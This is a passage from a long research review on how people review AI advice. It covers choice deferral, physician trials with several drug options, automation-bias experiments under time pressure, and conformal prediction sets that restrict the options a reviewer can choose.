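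Deadlines could increase or reduce deferral. In five studies, Dhar and Nowlis (1999) found in *The effect of time pressure on consumer choice deferral* that time pressure reduced deferral when conflict was high but not when it was low. This fits the idea that people in a hurry switch to a simpler rule, although the later replications call this kind of conflict experiment into question. Time pressure also reduced deferral when the options shared their bad features and differed in their good ones, but not when they shared their good features and differed in their bad ones. A clerk in a hurry might therefore choose quickly between two slow actions with different advantages, yet still put off a choice between two fast actions with different risks.

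Dhar and Nowlis also found that time pressure made people pay more attention to the features that set the options apart. Suppose an AI system misreads the date of an accident and proposes four actions that all assume the policy had expired. A hurried clerk who compares the four with one another could easily overlook the error. When the researchers presented the task purely as a decision about whether to choose any option, time pressure no longer reduced attention to shared features. The clerk might therefore do better to ask first whether any of the actions is acceptable.

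A deadline can also cause deferral. Medical Xpress' *People more likely to defer making decisions the longer they wait* (2016) describes a model by the psychologist Sudeep Bhatia in which a person defers a choice if they haven't made it by a certain time. An extra option can sometimes make the choice easier. In the article's example, a person torn between two cruises usually settles on the longer tropical one after seeing a shorter version of it, presumably because the longer one now looks good by comparison.

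### One drug or two

Redelmeier and Shafir (1995), in *Medical decision making in situations that offer multiple alternatives*, tested whether physicians react to extra options as shoppers were thought to. They mailed family physicians in Ontario the case of a patient with osteoarthritis and chronic hip pain, asked whether to start a new drug, and received 287 replies. Half of the physicians, chosen at random, could prescribe one drug, and the rest could choose between two similar drugs. Of the physicians offered one drug, 72% prescribed it, but only 53% of those offered two prescribed either. The researchers inferred that some physicians prescribed neither drug because they found it hard to decide between them.

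Redelmeier and Shafir found similar patterns among 352 neurologists and neurosurgeons, who set priorities for artery surgery, and among 41 members of Ontario's parliament. According to Stanford University News Service's *Common psychological pitfall can skew complex medical decisions*, legislators given two hospitals to consider closing were more likely to close none than those given one. Redelmeier and Shafir cautioned that such effects are "often mild and by no means rampant in medical decisions".

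For *Supervision of Students May Protect Academic Physicians from Cognitive Bias*, Roswarski and Murray (2006) sent an osteoarthritis case to 314 physicians affiliated with Indiana University's medical centre, and 192 replied. In his dissertation, *Human decision-making in medicine*, Roswarski calls the case a replication of the 1995 one. This time the second drug made no overall difference, as 54.5% of physicians prescribed a drug when one was available and 56.0% did when two were.

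The title refers to a difference between subgroups. Among physicians who did not supervise medical students, 33.3% held off with one drug and 63% with two, much as in 1995. Among those who did, 49.3% held off with one drug and 37% with two, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Roswarski and Murray concluded that supervision and experience protect physicians from the bias. But they also looked at experience, workload, fatigue and continuing education. If they had tested five unrelated characteristics and none had any effect, there would still be about an 18% chance of at least one result as strong as the one for non-supervisors. The idea deserves another test because many reviewers, like physicians who supervise students, have to explain their decisions to somebody.

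Altinger, Maher and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Suggested Care Alternatives and Decision-Making of Primary Care Physicians*, found the opposite effect in a randomised trial that gave 402 American physicians two written cases each. One was an updated version of the hip case, in which the current plan was to refer the patient to a surgeon and the alternative was to start an anti-inflammatory drug as well. In the other, a physician was about to renew a short supply of the opioid oxycodone for back pain when an alert suggested an anti-inflammatory drug instead. Across both cases, physicians chose an alternative in 44% of decisions when offered one and in 62% when offered two or more.

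All three teams used a version of the hip case, so the results are easiest to compare there:

| Physicians who added a drug in the hip case | One drug offered | Two drugs offered |
|---|---|---|
| Redelmeier and Shafir | 72% | 53% |
| Roswarski and Murray | 54.5% | 56.0% |
| Altinger and colleagues | 57.5% | 67.8% |
| Random picking | 50% | 67% |

The discussion in the 2025 paper gives 47% and 28% for the 1995 experiment. These appear to be the shares of physicians who did not prescribe when two drugs were available and when one was, respectively. Collins, a co-author of the 2025 trial, instead quotes the 72% and 53% from the original abstract in *More options, more action* (2025).

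### Could the physicians have picked at random?

The 2025 result needs care because adding alternatives makes physicians more likely to choose one even if they pick at random. If a physician picks at random among all the options, including the current plan, the chance of choosing an alternative is n/(n + 1) for n alternatives. As the bottom row of the table shows, this chance rises from 50% with one alternative to 67% with two, 75% with three and 80% with four. Given how many physicians saw each number of alternatives, random picking would have raised the trial's overall figure by about 20 percentage points, compared with the actual increase of 18 points. In the hip case, both figures are also fairly close to what random picking would produce.

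The opioid case allows a better test because some physicians saw three or four alternatives. The last column of the next table shows another possibility, that each drug independently has a 30.5% chance of appealing to a physician, as in the earlier argument about jams.

| Anti-inflammatory drugs offered | Physicians who chose one | Random picking | Independent appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.5% | 50% | 30.5% |
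| 2 | 55.2% | 67% | 52% |
| 3 | 58.8% | 75% | 66% |
| 4 | 55.2% | 80% | 77% |

The physicians clearly did not all pick at random, since the observed figures are lower in every group than random picking would produce and stop rising after two drugs. A mixture is harder to rule out. If 61% of the physicians picked at random and the others always kept the opioid, the result would be 30.5% with one drug, as observed, and about 45% across the groups with two or more, compared with an observed 56.4%. Random picking could then explain more than half of the increase, though probably not all of it.

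Altinger and colleagues consider random picking unlikely, partly because the survey company removed people who answered too fast or failed attention checks. But the researchers deliberately made the drugs evenly matched and wrote the cases so that keeping the current plan was also reasonable. A careful physician who saw no reason to prefer any option might well have picked one arbitrarily. The researchers also drew the drugs at random from a longer list to reduce the influence of personal preferences. This makes the groups comparable, but a physician who sees two drugs still has two chances to see one they like.

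The assumption that each drug appeals to physicians independently fits the result for two drugs well but predicts far too many prescriptions with four. Physicians who reject one anti-inflammatory drug may tend to reject them all, or a longer list may put some of them off. The trial can't distinguish between these explanations. Altinger and colleagues suggest that physicians group the drugs together, and that several drugs of one kind may look like a recommendation for that kind. In earlier work they cite, Tannenbaum and colleagues grouped aggressive treatments on one line and listed the preferred ones separately. Physicians were then 11 percentage points less likely to choose an aggressive treatment. An insurer's system that listed three versions of "request documents" and one of "pay in full" might likewise steer its clerks toward requesting documents.

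The two groups in the trial also differed more than random assignment usually produces. Women made up 58% of the physicians who saw one alternative and 41% of those who saw more. The survey company had removed 49 of the 451 participants after random assignment, which may have contributed to the imbalance.

The trial gives little evidence that a second or third option makes professionals postpone a decision. It can't show whether extra options cause mistakes, because every drug on the list was appropriate and the researchers told physicians that there was no single right answer. The physicians also worked from written cases without a deadline and saw at most four alternatives, which is very different from the position of a clerk who has fifteen proposed actions and two minutes per claim.

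The opioid case also reverses the usual roles in review, because the software questioned the physician's order. Choosing an anti-inflammatory drug meant following the alert, so the increase from 30.5% to 56.4% may reflect greater deference to the software as well as less attachment to the current plan. Any such deference was harmless in the trial, but it would lead reviewers to miss more errors if every suggestion on a list were wrong.

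## Experiments on reviewing AI advice under time pressure

Unlike the teams that ran the drug trials, researchers who study AI advice often set a time limit and include faulty advice. Some found that people in a hurry rely more on the AI, while others found no clear change or less reliance. Whether people see the advice before or after forming their own view may explain much of the disagreement.

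### Pathologists with ten seconds per image

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in images of stained tissue. All but three were qualified pathologists, and 15 of the 28 had more than 15 years of experience. The estimate matters because a genetic test can give a false negative if the sample contains too few tumour cells. Counting the cells takes too long for routine work, so pathologists judge by eye, and they often disagree.

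Each expert first judged 20 images alone. After a two-week break, they judged the same images again with an AI system's estimate on the screen. The system was a real cell detector that was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest. In both rounds, half of the images came with a 10-second countdown. The image blurred after 7.5 seconds, but the program still accepted late answers.

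The AI made the experts more accurate, reducing their average error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. Experts who had the AI and a ten-second limit therefore did slightly better than experts who had no AI and no countdown. The AI's benefit was statistically reliable, but there was no reliable sign that it was larger under time pressure.

### Weight of advice

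To measure how far the experts followed the AI, Rosbach and colleagues started from a standard measure called weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

Suppose a pathologist first estimates 30% tumour cells, the AI estimates 50%, and the pathologist settles on 40%. The pathologist has moved 10 of the 20 percentage points towards the AI's estimate, so the weight of advice is 0.5. It would be 0 if they had stayed at 30% and 1 if they had moved to 50%. A high weight isn't necessarily a mistake, since averaging two independent and equally good estimates is usually sensible.

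The measure can fall below 0 or rise above 1, so Rosbach and colleagues also reported a variant that stays between 0 and 1. It divides the size of the change by the sum of that change and the remaining distance to the advice. The variant also gives 0.5 in the example. But if the pathologist moves away from the AI's advice, from 30% to 20%, the ordinary weight is −0.5 and the variant is 0.25. The variant therefore counts some rejections of the advice as partial reliance.

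On this variant, average reliance rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it, a statistically significant difference. In a regression that keeps the direction of the change, the weight on the AI's estimate also rose with the countdown, from 0.41 to 0.48, while the weight on the expert's own earlier estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50.

These numbers are hard to interpret because no group judged the images twice without the AI. Some estimates would have changed after two weeks anyway. Hurried first estimates are also probably noisier, and noise alone would make them look less influential in the regression. An increase of 0.06 or 0.07 could partly reflect this.

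Experience seems to have mattered more than the countdown. On a four-level scale of experience, from under 5 years to over 15, each higher level was associated with 0.06 lower reliance. The most experienced experts would therefore be expected to score about 0.18 lower than the least experienced, but only two participants had under 5 years of experience.

### What the 7% figure counts

Rosbach and colleagues also counted cases of automation bias. They classified every estimate as above or below 25%, the share of tumour cells needed for one kind of DNA sequencing. They found 38 "negative consultations", in which an expert's estimate had been on the correct side of 25% without the AI but moved to the wrong side to match the AI's estimate.

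An earlier report on the same experiment, *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024), gives the calculation as 38/560, or about 7%. The 560 are all the estimates made with the AI, including those where the AI was right and those where the expert had been wrong from the start. The experts must therefore have given way in more than 7% of the cases where they were initially right and the AI was wrong, but neither report gives the number of such cases. If there were 100, the rate would be 38%, and if there were 200, it would be 19%.

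The experts also crossed to the AI's side of the threshold 29 times when the AI was right and they had been wrong. So 57% of these 67 changes made the classification worse, even though the AI reduced the average error. This can happen when large improvements don't cross the threshold but small changes for the worse do. For example, if the correct figure is 40%, moving an estimate from 60% to 45% reduces the error by 15 points but leaves the image on the same side of the threshold. If the correct figure is 26%, moving from 27% to 24% adds only one point of error but puts the image on the wrong side.

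There were 19 negative consultations with the countdown and 19 without, but with so few cases, the true rate could still have risen or fallen by about 4 percentage points. The mistakes were larger under the countdown, with an average error of 27.8 points compared with 19.4, and Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure made automation bias more severe. However, the errors varied so much in size that this difference could easily be due to chance. Its standard error is about 6 points if the cases are treated as independent. The evidence that time pressure increased reliance across all images is stronger than the evidence that it made mistakes larger.

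### When the AI repeats the expert's mistake

In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) used the same data to study confirmation bias, here the tendency of experts to accept faulty advice more readily when it resembles their own faulty judgment. They selected cases in which the final estimate was more than 5 points off and the expert's first estimate, the AI's estimate and the final estimate all erred in the same direction. The further the AI's estimate was from the expert's first estimate, the further the final estimate was from the AI's. For every 10 points of initial disagreement, the final gap was 6.5 points without the countdown and 5.6 with it. The researchers interpreted the smaller gap as weaker confirmation bias under time pressure.

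The apparent weakening may simply be the increase in reliance measured a second time. An expert who always gave the AI's advice a weight of 0.35 would also end up 6.5 points away from it for every 10 points of disagreement. A weight of 0.44 would produce the 5.6 points.

Rosbach and colleagues recognised that fixed weights could produce this kind of pattern, so they ran another analysis. The AI's estimate had a weight of 0.60 in the expert's final estimate when it was within 15 points of the expert's faulty first estimate, compared with 0.43 when it was further away. Experts were also more confident when the AI's estimate was close to their first one, at 3.9 out of 5 compared with 3.2. This is better evidence of confirmation bias, but the researchers didn't split this analysis by time pressure, so we still don't know whether a deadline weakens the bias.

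### Puzzles with advice first or advice second

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2024), Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues had online participants play doctors treating sick aliens. In each puzzle, participants used a list of symptoms and a set of rules to work out which medicine to prescribe. The best medicine scored 1 point, a less effective one half a point, and a wrong one nothing. The AI recommended the best medicine about 60% of the time, a less effective one 20% and a wrong one 20%.

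Some participants saw the AI's recommendation together with the puzzle. Others answered first, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer. Another group had no AI, and another got a random mixture. Under time pressure, one clock showed the time left in the session and another counted down 60 seconds for each puzzle. The second clock turned red at zero, but participants could still answer.

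In the first experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without the clocks. Among those who saw the advice first, agreement with faulty recommendations (inferior or wrong) rose only from 51% to 56%, which could be chance. But people who had worked against the clock once kept hurrying after it disappeared. Swaroop and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment in which each of 316 people worked either with or without the clocks for 20 minutes:

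| | No time pressure | Time pressure |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice first:** agreed with faulty advice | 41% | 59% |
| Average score per puzzle | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Seconds per puzzle | 76 | 41 |
| **Own answer first:** agreed with faulty advice | 36% | 44% |
| Average score per puzzle | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Seconds per puzzle | 79 | 55 |
| **No AI:** average score per puzzle | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Seconds per puzzle | 86 | 44 |

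Time pressure clearly increased agreement with faulty recommendations among people who saw the advice first. Their scores hardly fell, partly because following the AI gave them the best answer whenever the AI was right.

A manager who watched only the average score would miss how many faulty recommendations participants accept. At 76 seconds per puzzle, a participant finishes about 16 puzzles in 20 minutes and accepts 2 or 3 faulty recommendations. Under time pressure, at 41 seconds per puzzle, the participant finishes about 29, nearly twice as many, but accepts 7 faulty recommendations, more than twice as many.

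People in the first experiment kept hurrying after the time limit ended, so studies that compare the same people with and without a limit, as the pathologist study did, may understate the limit's effect. Reviewers at work may also keep rushing after a busy spell ends.

Participants who often agreed with faulty advice in the first half of the session tended to do so in the second half too, but the personality questionnaires didn't reliably predict who they would be.

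### Time to look and time to reconsider

A single countdown can limit both the time people have to look at a case and the time they have to reconsider after the AI's advice arrives. According to Swaroop and colleagues, Cao and colleagues (2023) varied the two separately with people who answered before seeing the AI's recommendation. Less time to look at the case did not consistently increase reliance on the AI, and the effect depended on the task. Less time to reconsider usually reduced reliance, perhaps because people who run out of time keep the answer they already have.

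Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, also asked for people's own answers first. They paid 302 online workers to judge whether 24 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, and showed them an AI's verdict after each first answer. The AI was wrong on half of the selected reviews. Every worker judged eight reviews under each of three payment rules. One rule paid $0.50 for each correct answer, another also took away $0.80 for each wrong one, and the last paid $0.50 only for correct answers given within 30 seconds.

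The researchers measured how often workers switched to correct advice after a wrong first answer, and how often they kept a correct first answer when the advice was wrong. The payment rule did not significantly predict either measure. It did predict accuracy, which was slightly lower under the time limit. Workers with a 30-second limit took only about 20 seconds on average, so they rushed more than they needed to. When wrong answers cost them money, they spent 40% longer on the first answer and 10% longer considering the advice, but they were hardly more accurate.

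One group in this experiment read explanations written by ChatGPT. The researchers had asked ChatGPT to justify whichever verdict the AI gave, so it could make an equally good case that the same review was genuine or fake. Without extra pressure, workers with these explanations used the advice better on both measures. The advantage disappeared under either kind of pressure, but this finding is tentative because the regressions give it little support.

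### Luggage screening and military decisions

*The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 36 Belgian military cadets and officers played the role of drone operators. They had 4 or 15 seconds to decide whether to attack, with or without an AI recommendation, which appeared after they had reviewed the details. In some scenarios the right decision was obvious, while others were moral dilemmas in which an attack would remove an enemy but might kill civilians. Participants attacked in 96% of the scenarios where an attack was clearly justified, 2% of those where it clearly wasn't, and 60% of the moral dilemmas.

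The type of scenario was the only factor with a reported effect on these decisions. Salatino and colleagues don't report how often participants followed the AI, and the dilemmas had no agreed right answer, so the experiment can't show whether time pressure increased deference. Time pressure did slightly reduce how responsible participants felt, from 73.3 to 70.8 on a scale from −100 to 100. Working with the AI had a larger effect, lowering the average from 75.2 to 69.1. If reviewers react the same way, they may care less about the loss from a missed fault and have less reason to check.

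Salatino and colleagues also describe an experiment by Tatasciore and Loft (2024) in which participants accepted or rejected automated advice about which unmanned vehicle to send on a mission. Participants given 12 seconds spotted wrong advice less often than those given 25 seconds. Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues studied a missile-planning task in which users could choose when to use the automation. Users turned to it more often under time pressure, but their overall strategies did not change significantly.

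Rieger and Manzey (2022), in *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, gave participants 4.5 or 9 seconds per X-ray image in a luggage-screening task. Participants worked without an aid, with a highly reliable aid, or with a less reliable one. The advice came before their own inspection in one experiment and after it in the other. Time pressure made decisions worse, and the aid reduced this effect only when its advice came after the inspection. Participants with an aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done alone.

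Rosbach and colleagues later cited this work as evidence that time pressure can reduce reliance, while Salatino and colleagues cited it as support for over-reliance, because participants agreed with many wrong recommendations. Both descriptions could be accurate, since people can follow an aid less often and still accept many of its errors. "Relied more" or "relied less" is therefore a poor summary of how a deadline affects a reviewer.

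### Why the order of advice could matter

An invented example shows how the same deadline could increase or decrease reliance on the AI. Suppose a pathologist looking at an image alone would estimate 30% tumour cells, and the AI's estimate is 50%. With enough time, the pathologist settles on 40% whichever estimate comes first. If the AI's estimate comes first, they start at 50% and move down as they study the image. A deadline that stops them halfway leaves them at 45%, a weight of advice of 0.75. If their own estimate comes first, they start at 30% and move up, and the same deadline leaves them at 35%, a weight of 0.25.

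Several of the results fit this account. Reliance increased under time pressure when the pathologists and the puzzle solvers saw the advice along with the case. When people answered before seeing the advice, Cao and colleagues found that less time to reconsider usually reduced reliance, while Haduong and Smith found no reliable change. The pathologists had also judged each image without the AI, but two weeks earlier, so they had probably forgotten most of their answers by the time they saw the AI's estimate.

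The best direct comparison comes from the second puzzle experiment, but the evidence is weak. Agreement with faulty advice rose by 18 percentage points when the advice came first and by 8 when it came second. The 10-point difference has a standard error of about 9, so it could be due to chance. Order is a plausible explanation for the disagreement, but testing it requires a larger experiment that varies both order and time pressure.

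### How hard the advice is to check

The tasks also differ in how much a person can learn by looking longer. In the puzzles, everything needed to find the best medicine was on the screen, so a deadline took away time that participants could have used well. People are barely better than chance at spotting fake hotel reviews, with about 55% accuracy, so more time gives them little extra evidence. It isn't surprising that the 30-second limit made only a small difference on that task.

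Checking that advice works can also be easier than finding something better. A puzzle solver could quickly verify that an inferior medicine worked, but had to go through the other rules to find the better one. The insurance clerk faces the same problem when the best action is missing from her list.

Each of these outputs was only a percentage, a label, a medicine or a recommendation to attack, so participants could read it in a few seconds, even under the tightest limits. A developer reviewing a long code change, or a physician reviewing a drafted report of several pages, may run out of time before reading the whole output. We can't tell from these experiments how often such reviewers would approve the part they hadn't read. Time pressure may have a larger effect on the review of long outputs than it did in these experiments, because reviewers can't check what they don't have time to read.

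### How often the AI is wrong

Following the AI's advice can improve results if the AI is good enough. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* describes work by Rice and Keller (2009), in which operators with plenty of time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid alone. Operators under time pressure followed the aid more and did as well as it or better.

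This is good news for overall accuracy, but it may be bad news for review. Suppose that hurrying makes a reviewer less likely to reject anything, whether sound or faulty:

| Invented example | Unhurried | Hurried |
|---|---|---|
| Sound outputs wrongly rejected | 10% | 2% |
| Faulty outputs caught | 40% | 10% |
| Correct decisions if the AI is right 95% of the time | 87.5% | 93.6% |
| Correct decisions if the AI is right 50% of the time | 65% | 54% |

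With the better AI, the hurried reviewer makes more correct decisions. But among 1,000 outputs, 50 of them faulty, missed faults rise from 30 to 45. If the reviewer's job is to catch faults, and a miss does much more harm than a false alarm, the hurried reviewer is worse at the job despite the higher accuracy.

This may explain some, but not all, of the disagreement between studies. Rieger and Manzey found no overall benefit from time pressure even with a highly reliable aid. The details of the task probably matter too, since luggage screeners have to search each image themselves to spot a wrong recommendation.

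Faults were also far more common in several of these experiments than in most systems that organisations would use. The AI was wrong on half of the hotel reviews and gave a suboptimal answer to 40% of the puzzles. The low-prevalence effect suggests that reviewers would miss a larger share of faults when faults are rarer, so these experiments can't be used to estimate the miss rate in a workplace where the AI is usually right.

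### A countdown is not a workload

Most of these experiments gave people a fixed number of seconds per case. Rosbach and colleagues point out that pathologists normally feel time pressure from the number of specimens waiting, not from a time limit for each one. A pathologist with 60 specimens can spend 10 seconds on an easy one and 10 minutes on a hard one, but a 10-second countdown for each specimen removes that choice.

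A heavy workload could therefore do less harm than a countdown if reviewers spend their time where it is most useful, or more harm because it lasts all day and combines with fatigue. The puzzle experiment came closest to a real workload because participants wanted to get through as many patients as possible in 20 minutes, but even there a second clock encouraged them to finish each puzzle within a minute.

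### Why these experiments say little about deferral

The pathologists, puzzle solvers and hotel-review judges had no button for "not sure" or "ask a colleague". They had to answer before moving on, but they could answer late. The hotel-review judges lost only their bonus if they did. The drone operators moved on automatically if they missed the deadline, which amounts to a decision by default. Salatino and colleagues don't analyse these missed deadlines, although comparing the 4-second and 15-second conditions would have shown how often time pressure kept people from deciding.

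People who are forced to answer can make errors on questions they would otherwise have skipped. In the hotel-review task, workers gained $0.50 for a correct answer and lost $0.80 for a wrong one, so they would have done better to skip any review unless they were more than 62% sure. Typical accuracy was around 55%, so many workers would have had good reason to skip most of the reviews. Because workers had to answer, Haduong and Smith could record only their guesses.

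The same may be true of the pathologists. An expert who can't tell after ten seconds whether a sample contains enough tumour cells would normally look again or ask for a second opinion. In the experiment, the AI's estimate was the only second opinion available, so some of the extra reliance on it under the countdown may have come from pathologists who would otherwise have deferred the decision. Time pressure sometimes reduced deferral among shoppers too, but they had no AI to rely on.

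To find out what reviewers do, an experiment would need to let them escalate cases, with realistic consequences such as a delay for the patient or extra work for a colleague, and record what happened to those cases. If a deadline reduced escalations and increased misses by about the same number, it would be pushing reviewers to accept the AI's advice on cases they would otherwise have escalated. If it increased escalations and left misses unchanged, the main problem would be the backlog of cases for the senior radiologist.

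## Experiments in which an AI limits the options

In most experiments on AI advice, people received a single recommendation. An AI system can instead offer a short list of answers, and some systems require the reviewer to choose from it. A short list gives a hurried reviewer less to compare, but it may leave out the right answer. Researchers have tested such lists on people who named objects in pictures or fought a simulated wildfire. The US Air Force, by contrast, has tried AI tools that produce far more options than its officers would.

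### How an algorithm builds the list

A prediction set is a short list of answers, chosen by an algorithm, that contains the right one with a stated probability. The usual way to build one is conformal prediction, which works with any model that gives each possible answer a probability. Suppose an insurer wants lists that contain the right action for at least 90% of claims:

1. The model gives each action a probability. For one claim, these are 0.55 for paying in full, 0.25 for requesting documents, 0.12 for paying in part and 0.08 for calling an investigator. Each action's score is 1 minus its probability, so the scores are 0.45, 0.75, 0.88 and 0.92. A low score means that the model considers the action likely.
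2. The insurer takes 99 old claims that it did not use to train the model and whose right action it knows. It calculates the score of the right action for each.
3. It sorts these 99 scores from low to high and uses the 90th as the cut-off. In general, the cut-off is the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where n is the number of old claims and α is the accepted error rate. Suppose the 90th score is 0.80.
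4. For each new claim, the insurer keeps every action with a score of 0.80 or less. The clerk in this example sees two actions, paying in full and requesting documents.

If the new claim comes from the same mix as the old ones, the score of its right action is equally likely to land in any of 100 positions among the 99 old scores, so it has a 90% chance of falling at or below the cut-off. The list gets longer as the model's confidence falls.

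The 90% is an average over all claims. If nine in ten claims are routine, the lists could contain the right action for 94% of those and only 54% of the rest. A clerk deciding an unusual claim therefore can't infer from the average how likely its list is to contain the right action. Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, warn that the guarantee may not hold for subgroups, such as the cases that get long lists. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, argue that the value of prediction sets to decision makers is still hard to establish because it is unclear how such guarantees relate to people's goals and strategies.

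### Short lists and long lists

If a reviewer has to choose from the list, their chance of success is

P(success) = P(truth in set) × P(person picks it, given that it is there)

A longer list raises the first probability but usually lowers the second. In an invented example, the best length is somewhere in the middle:

| Options on the list | Right answer is on the list | Person picks it if it is there | Success |
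|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85% | 95% | 81% |
| 5 | 95% | 88% | 84% |
| 10 | 99% | 78% | 77% |

A deadline could change which list length is best. Suppose hurrying lowers the middle column to 92%, 80% and 60%, because people don't get to the end of the longer lists. Success is then 78% with two options, 76% with five and 59% with ten, so the shortest list is best. A designer who chose the length by testing unhurried people would have made the list too long for people in a hurry. This is only an inference, since the trials of prediction sets described here did not compare deadlines.

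### Naming objects from a restricted list

Conformal prediction gives longer lists to harder cases, so people would do worse with long lists even if length itself made no difference. To separate the effect of length from that of difficulty, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, showed people the same pictures with lists of different lengths. Their 2,751 online participants gave 194,407 answers about 1,200 distorted photographs, each from one of 16 categories, such as chair, dog or truck.

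When the right label was on the list, participants chose it more often from a shorter list, except on easy pictures, which almost everyone got right. This supports the trade-off but doesn't show that long lists overwhelmed anyone. Someone guessing at random would also do better with a shorter list, choosing correctly half the time from two labels and a fifth of the time from five.

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez also compared a strict version, in which participants had to choose from the list, with a lenient one that let them choose "Other" and name a different label. Participants were more accurate with the strict version at every cut-off worth considering. On their own, people were right 76.0% of the time and the AI was right 84.8% of the time.

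The researchers explain this by counting two kinds of answer in the lenient version. Participants sometimes supplied the right label when it was missing from the list, but more often they gave a wrong label when the right one was there. The second count includes people who picked a wrong label from the list, which they could also have done in the strict version, so we can't tell from it how many mistakes the "Other" option caused. The overall comparison does suggest that the option caused more mistakes than it prevented.

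### Fighting a simulated wildfire

*Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) applied the same idea to a series of linked decisions. In the experiment, 1,600 people each played ten rounds of a game about a fire in a forest of 100 tiles. At each step, the player put out one burning tile, and the fire then spread to some of the neighbouring tiles. An AI system limited which burning tiles the player could choose, and there was no "Other" option.

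The AI scored every burning tile, and the program rescaled the scores to run from 0 for the worst tile to 1 for the best. The player could choose any tile whose score was within a set margin of the best. If the scores were 1.00, 0.95, 0.91 and 0.60, a margin of 0.1 would leave the first three. A margin of 1 allows any tile, and a margin of 0 allows practically only the AI's favourite. The program also added a small random boost to every score except the best. Without the boost, a tiny change in the margin could suddenly add a tile to the list. The boost makes results change gradually with the margin, so a test of one margin is informative about nearby ones.

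Straitouri and colleagues searched for the best margin with a bandit algorithm, which divides a limited number of trials among options whose payoffs are unknown. It splits the possible margins into two ranges, 0 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 1, and tries the midpoint of each a few times. It then drops any range that does clearly worse than the best, halves the ranges that remain and tests their midpoints more often. The researchers ran it on results from games that people had already played. One run used 30,000 trials, but people had played only 16,000 games, so it must have reused some results. A hospital or insurer would have to find out whether it could tune a list with far fewer trials.

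With the best margin, around 0.1, players scored 29.65% better than people who played without help and 2.31% better than the AI alone. Players lose about one point for every tile that catches fire, so these figures mean roughly 30% and 2% fewer tiles lost. On a map where the AI would lose 40 tiles, a player with the list would lose about 39. These gains may be slightly overstated, because the researchers tested about 45 margins and reported the best result from the same games they used to choose the margin.

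Still, people improved the results of an AI that was much better at the game than they were, without having to judge when to trust it. But a high average score doesn't mean people can catch the AI's faults. If the AI were good enough, the margin with the highest average score could be 0, and the reviewer could only click on the AI's single proposal.

### Lists that people may ignore

Cresswell and colleagues let participants choose answers that weren't on the AI's list. In their preregistered trial, 450 people named objects in pictures shown for 0.22 seconds, identified the emotion in online comments, or classified names in sentences. They got either no help, a fixed list of the AI's three most likely answers, or a prediction set. The researchers made both kinds of list about equally likely to contain the right answer, but the prediction sets were shorter, averaging 1.7 to 2.5 answers.

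People were more accurate with prediction sets than with fixed lists on all three tasks, by 0.4 to 0.7 standard deviations. They were also more accurate than people with no help, but not consistently faster. On the emotion task, the group without AI was the fastest, perhaps because the other groups also had to read a list. Managers therefore can't assume that shortlists will help reviewers clear a queue faster.

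In a follow-up on the emotion task, another 50 people received sets averaging 2.8 answers instead of 2.5. Their accuracy was 56.9%, compared with 59.1% for people given the shorter sets, but a difference that small could easily be due to chance. The AI alone would have scored 67.2%. On the name task, the AI was also more accurate than the people it helped, but on the picture task it was not.

Prediction sets helped most when they contained only one answer, so much of the benefit may have come from people deferring to an AI that was confident and usually right, rather than from having a manageable number of options. Deferring can do harm when the AI is weak. The AI was poor at recognising some objects, such as batteries, bandages and buckets, and people who had its help tended to do worse on those objects than people without it.

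In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) found more mixed results with 600 participants. Each person labelled 16 pictures with no help, with the AI's top answer, with its top ten answers, or with a prediction set. People were less accurate with prediction sets than with the AI's top answers on ordinary pictures, but more accurate on pictures the researchers had spoiled with effects such as blur, snow or frost.

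One reason for the poor result on ordinary pictures may be that the top ten answers included the right one 97.9% of the time, compared with about 95% for the prediction sets. The sets could also be very long, with more than 100 labels for nearly 5% of the 25,000 ordinary pictures from which the researchers drew their examples. An algorithm guaranteed to include the right answer 95% of the time may have to produce some lists that are too long for people to read.

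### A model of the right number

*Right-Sizing Communication and Recommendation Set Size in AI-Assisted Search* (Dong, Jhunjhunwala and Kanoria, 2026) presents a mathematical model of how many products an AI assistant should recommend. A shopper tells the assistant what they want, the assistant recommends n products, and the shopper picks the best. Describing one's wishes more precisely takes effort, and so does searching a longer list, so the best n depends on which takes less effort. If the assistant draws its recommendations from its estimate of what the shopper might want, combining a partial description with a list of several products can be best. If it can also adjust how closely the recommendations follow the description, the best policy for products with many features is to rely on either the description or the list, whichever takes less effort.

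Dong and colleagues give an example with 15 features in which the best list has 15 products. Their approximate formula for the best number of products, n = exp(αd), gives only 9 or 10 when the number of features, d, is 15 and α has the stated value of 0.15, so the example is a rough guide at best. The model also treats the effort of searching as rising with the logarithm of n, so going from 10 products to 20 is no harder than going from 1 to 2. But a clerk who has to check each proposed action against the file would take about twice as long with 20 actions as with 10, so her best list would be shorter than the model's. Based on the model, a useful alternative to a long list may be to let the clerk tell the system more about what she needs before it proposes anything.

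### Thousands of options in an hour

The US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH, is a series of exercises with AI tools for planning military operations. The tools propose "courses of action", such as which aircraft and weapon to use against a target. In DASH 2, held in July 2025, teams of officers worked with and without such tools.

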